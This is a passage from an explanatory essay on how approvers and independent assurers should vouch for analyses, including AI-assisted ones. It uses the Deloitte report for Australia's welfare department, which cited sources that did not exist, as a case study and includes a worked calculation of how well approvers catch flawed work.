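The approver reviews the assurer's evidence, questions the analyst, and confirms in writing that the analysis meets its requirements and is good enough for its purpose, but is not expected to redo the analysis. The evidence can include an assurance statement, which lists the checks and the known limitations, and a log showing who made each assumption and who accepted it. If there was too little time for proper checks, the statement should record this. The effort spent on all of this should be proportionate to how much the analysis will affect the decision.

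SR 26-2 and the AQuA Book are both based on professional experience, and neither offers experimental evidence that organisations that follow it make better decisions. Their shared main point is that someone other than the person who produced an analysis should also vouch for it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave the consultancy Deloitte a A$440,000 contract to review the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to people who must meet obligations, such as looking for work, to keep their welfare payments. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and an article that did not exist.

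The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released letters that describe some of the errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney about conditions on welfare, and cited it to support a point about modular software. According to Fortune (2025), the report also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

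Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. He had an advantage over most reviewers because he knew their work, much as the colleague in customer support knew about the billing fault. He told the press, and on 22 August the department received a journalist's questions and asked Deloitte for an answer the same day.

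Deloitte's explanation is in a letter that the Department of Finance released. The department had agreed to one use of generative AI, to help analyse the system's code, after Deloitte submitted a proposal covering the risks and how to reduce them. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. These last two uses, which looked like tidying up, caused the errors.

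The department was angry about the errors and about how it learned their cause. Deloitte wrote that it had told the department the "nature and cause of the errors". Deputy secretary Tania Rishniw replied that Deloitte had never told the department that generative AI was responsible. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Accounting Times later reported that Deloitte would give a partial refund.

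Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a new review, and the department posted a corrected report on 3 October, according to Region. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may well be true, since a false footnote doesn't make an analysis of code wrong. But readers who find invented sources have less reason to trust the parts of the report they can't check. Deloitte said in its covering letter that it had added the agreed use of AI to the methodology sections, but did not mention adding the two uses that caused the errors.

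Deloitte's own review before delivery should have caught the invented sources. Its staff had been trained to check AI output against source materials, but by Deloitte's account the review corrected only some of the errors. In the AQuA Book's terms, this was a failure of assurance. Whoever approved the report for release could have asked the assurer whether somebody had opened every source.

The department had a second opportunity when it accepted the report. Under the AQuA Book, which is British guidance, a department that commissions outside analysis stays accountable for making sure that it meets the required standard. This rule did not bind the department, but it is reasonable. A junior official could have picked 20 references at random and looked them up in an afternoon. If one in ten was false, the official would have had about an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference.

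Looking up a title shows only that the source exists. Somebody would have had to read Carney's article to discover that it did not support the point about software. An AI system could do a first pass on both checks, as long as a person examined whatever it flagged.

### Is an approver who cannot follow the analysis any use?

The chief executive in the example may never have opened the agent's code, and might not understand it if she did. One view is that her signature would be a formality. An American Banker article points out that Enron had a risk committee, and its auditor Arthur Andersen had quality controls, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. It argues that these controls were designed to confirm decisions, not to challenge them. An empty approval can also do harm, because colleagues who see a signature may stop checking for themselves.

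A footnote in the OCC's own framework discloses that the OCC prepared the document with the help of AI and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". It doesn't include that person's name or describe the checks they made. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), a senior official, James M. Gallagher, signed the bulletin, so there is somebody to ask. But the footnote alone would not help a reader decide how much to trust any particular sentence.

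The other view is that senior people have always approved work they could not do themselves. A minister does not rerun the economists' figures, but she can insist that somebody competent has tested them, refuse approval if nobody has, and take responsibility for the decision. A named person also gives everyone else someone to take objections to. An article in American Banker argues that every bank should be able to name the individual, not just a committee, accountable for each agent in its critical business processes.

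Some simple arithmetic helps to settle which view is right in a given case. Suppose that a share f of the analyses reaching an approver are seriously flawed. The approver refuses a flawed one with probability d and a sound one with probability r. Among the analyses that she approves, the share with a serious flaw is:

f(1 − d) ÷ [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

If a fifth of the analyses are flawed, the results are:

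| Approver | Flawed analyses refused | Sound analyses refused | Flawed share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Refuses at random | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Acts on every objection from a good assurer | 60% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Overrules half of those objections | 30% | 2.5% | 15.2% |

An approver adds no information by signing everything or by refusing work at random to look strict. If she relies on a good assurer, she roughly halves the share of flawed analyses without understanding any of them. She loses more than half of that benefit if she overrules every second objection from the assurer because the budget is due.

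The approver doesn't have to understand the code, but an independent assurer does, and the approver has to take the assurer's objections into account. The assurer should report directly to the approver, including on anything left unchecked. If the head of finance relays the findings instead, the approver may never learn that the cancellations file could contain duplicates.

The approver also has to understand the decision. The chief executive should be able to explain without notes what the forecast is for, which assumptions could change the budget, and what would make her reopen it. If she cannot do this after half an hour with the analyst and the assurer, either the analysis is not ready or she is the wrong person to approve it.

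The approver also needs a real chance to refuse. If she first sees a forecast an hour before the board meeting, she has little choice but to sign. It helps if she can also give limited approval, such as for a smaller budget or for one quarter only. A record of past refusals and conditions is good evidence that she has this power. If she has approved 200 analyses in a row without a question, somebody should look at a few of them again, though they may have been excellent.

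Finally, approval should apply to one version and one use. Deloitte's errors entered at the end of the project, when people tend to think the substance is finished. An agent can rewrite a whole forecast in the time it takes to fix a typo, so any change after approval should suspend that approval until somebody has compared the two versions.

If the company gave the chief executive the final say on Decision 14, and had an analyst from operations repeat the checks, her approval might read:

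"I approve the 9 November version of this analysis for the 2027 budget only. I relied on a recalculation by an analyst in operations, who told me that nobody has checked the cancellations file for duplicates. We do not know how many cancellations the billing fault caused, so £325,000 stays unspent until I release it. This approval ends on 31 December 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the code, the data or the use."
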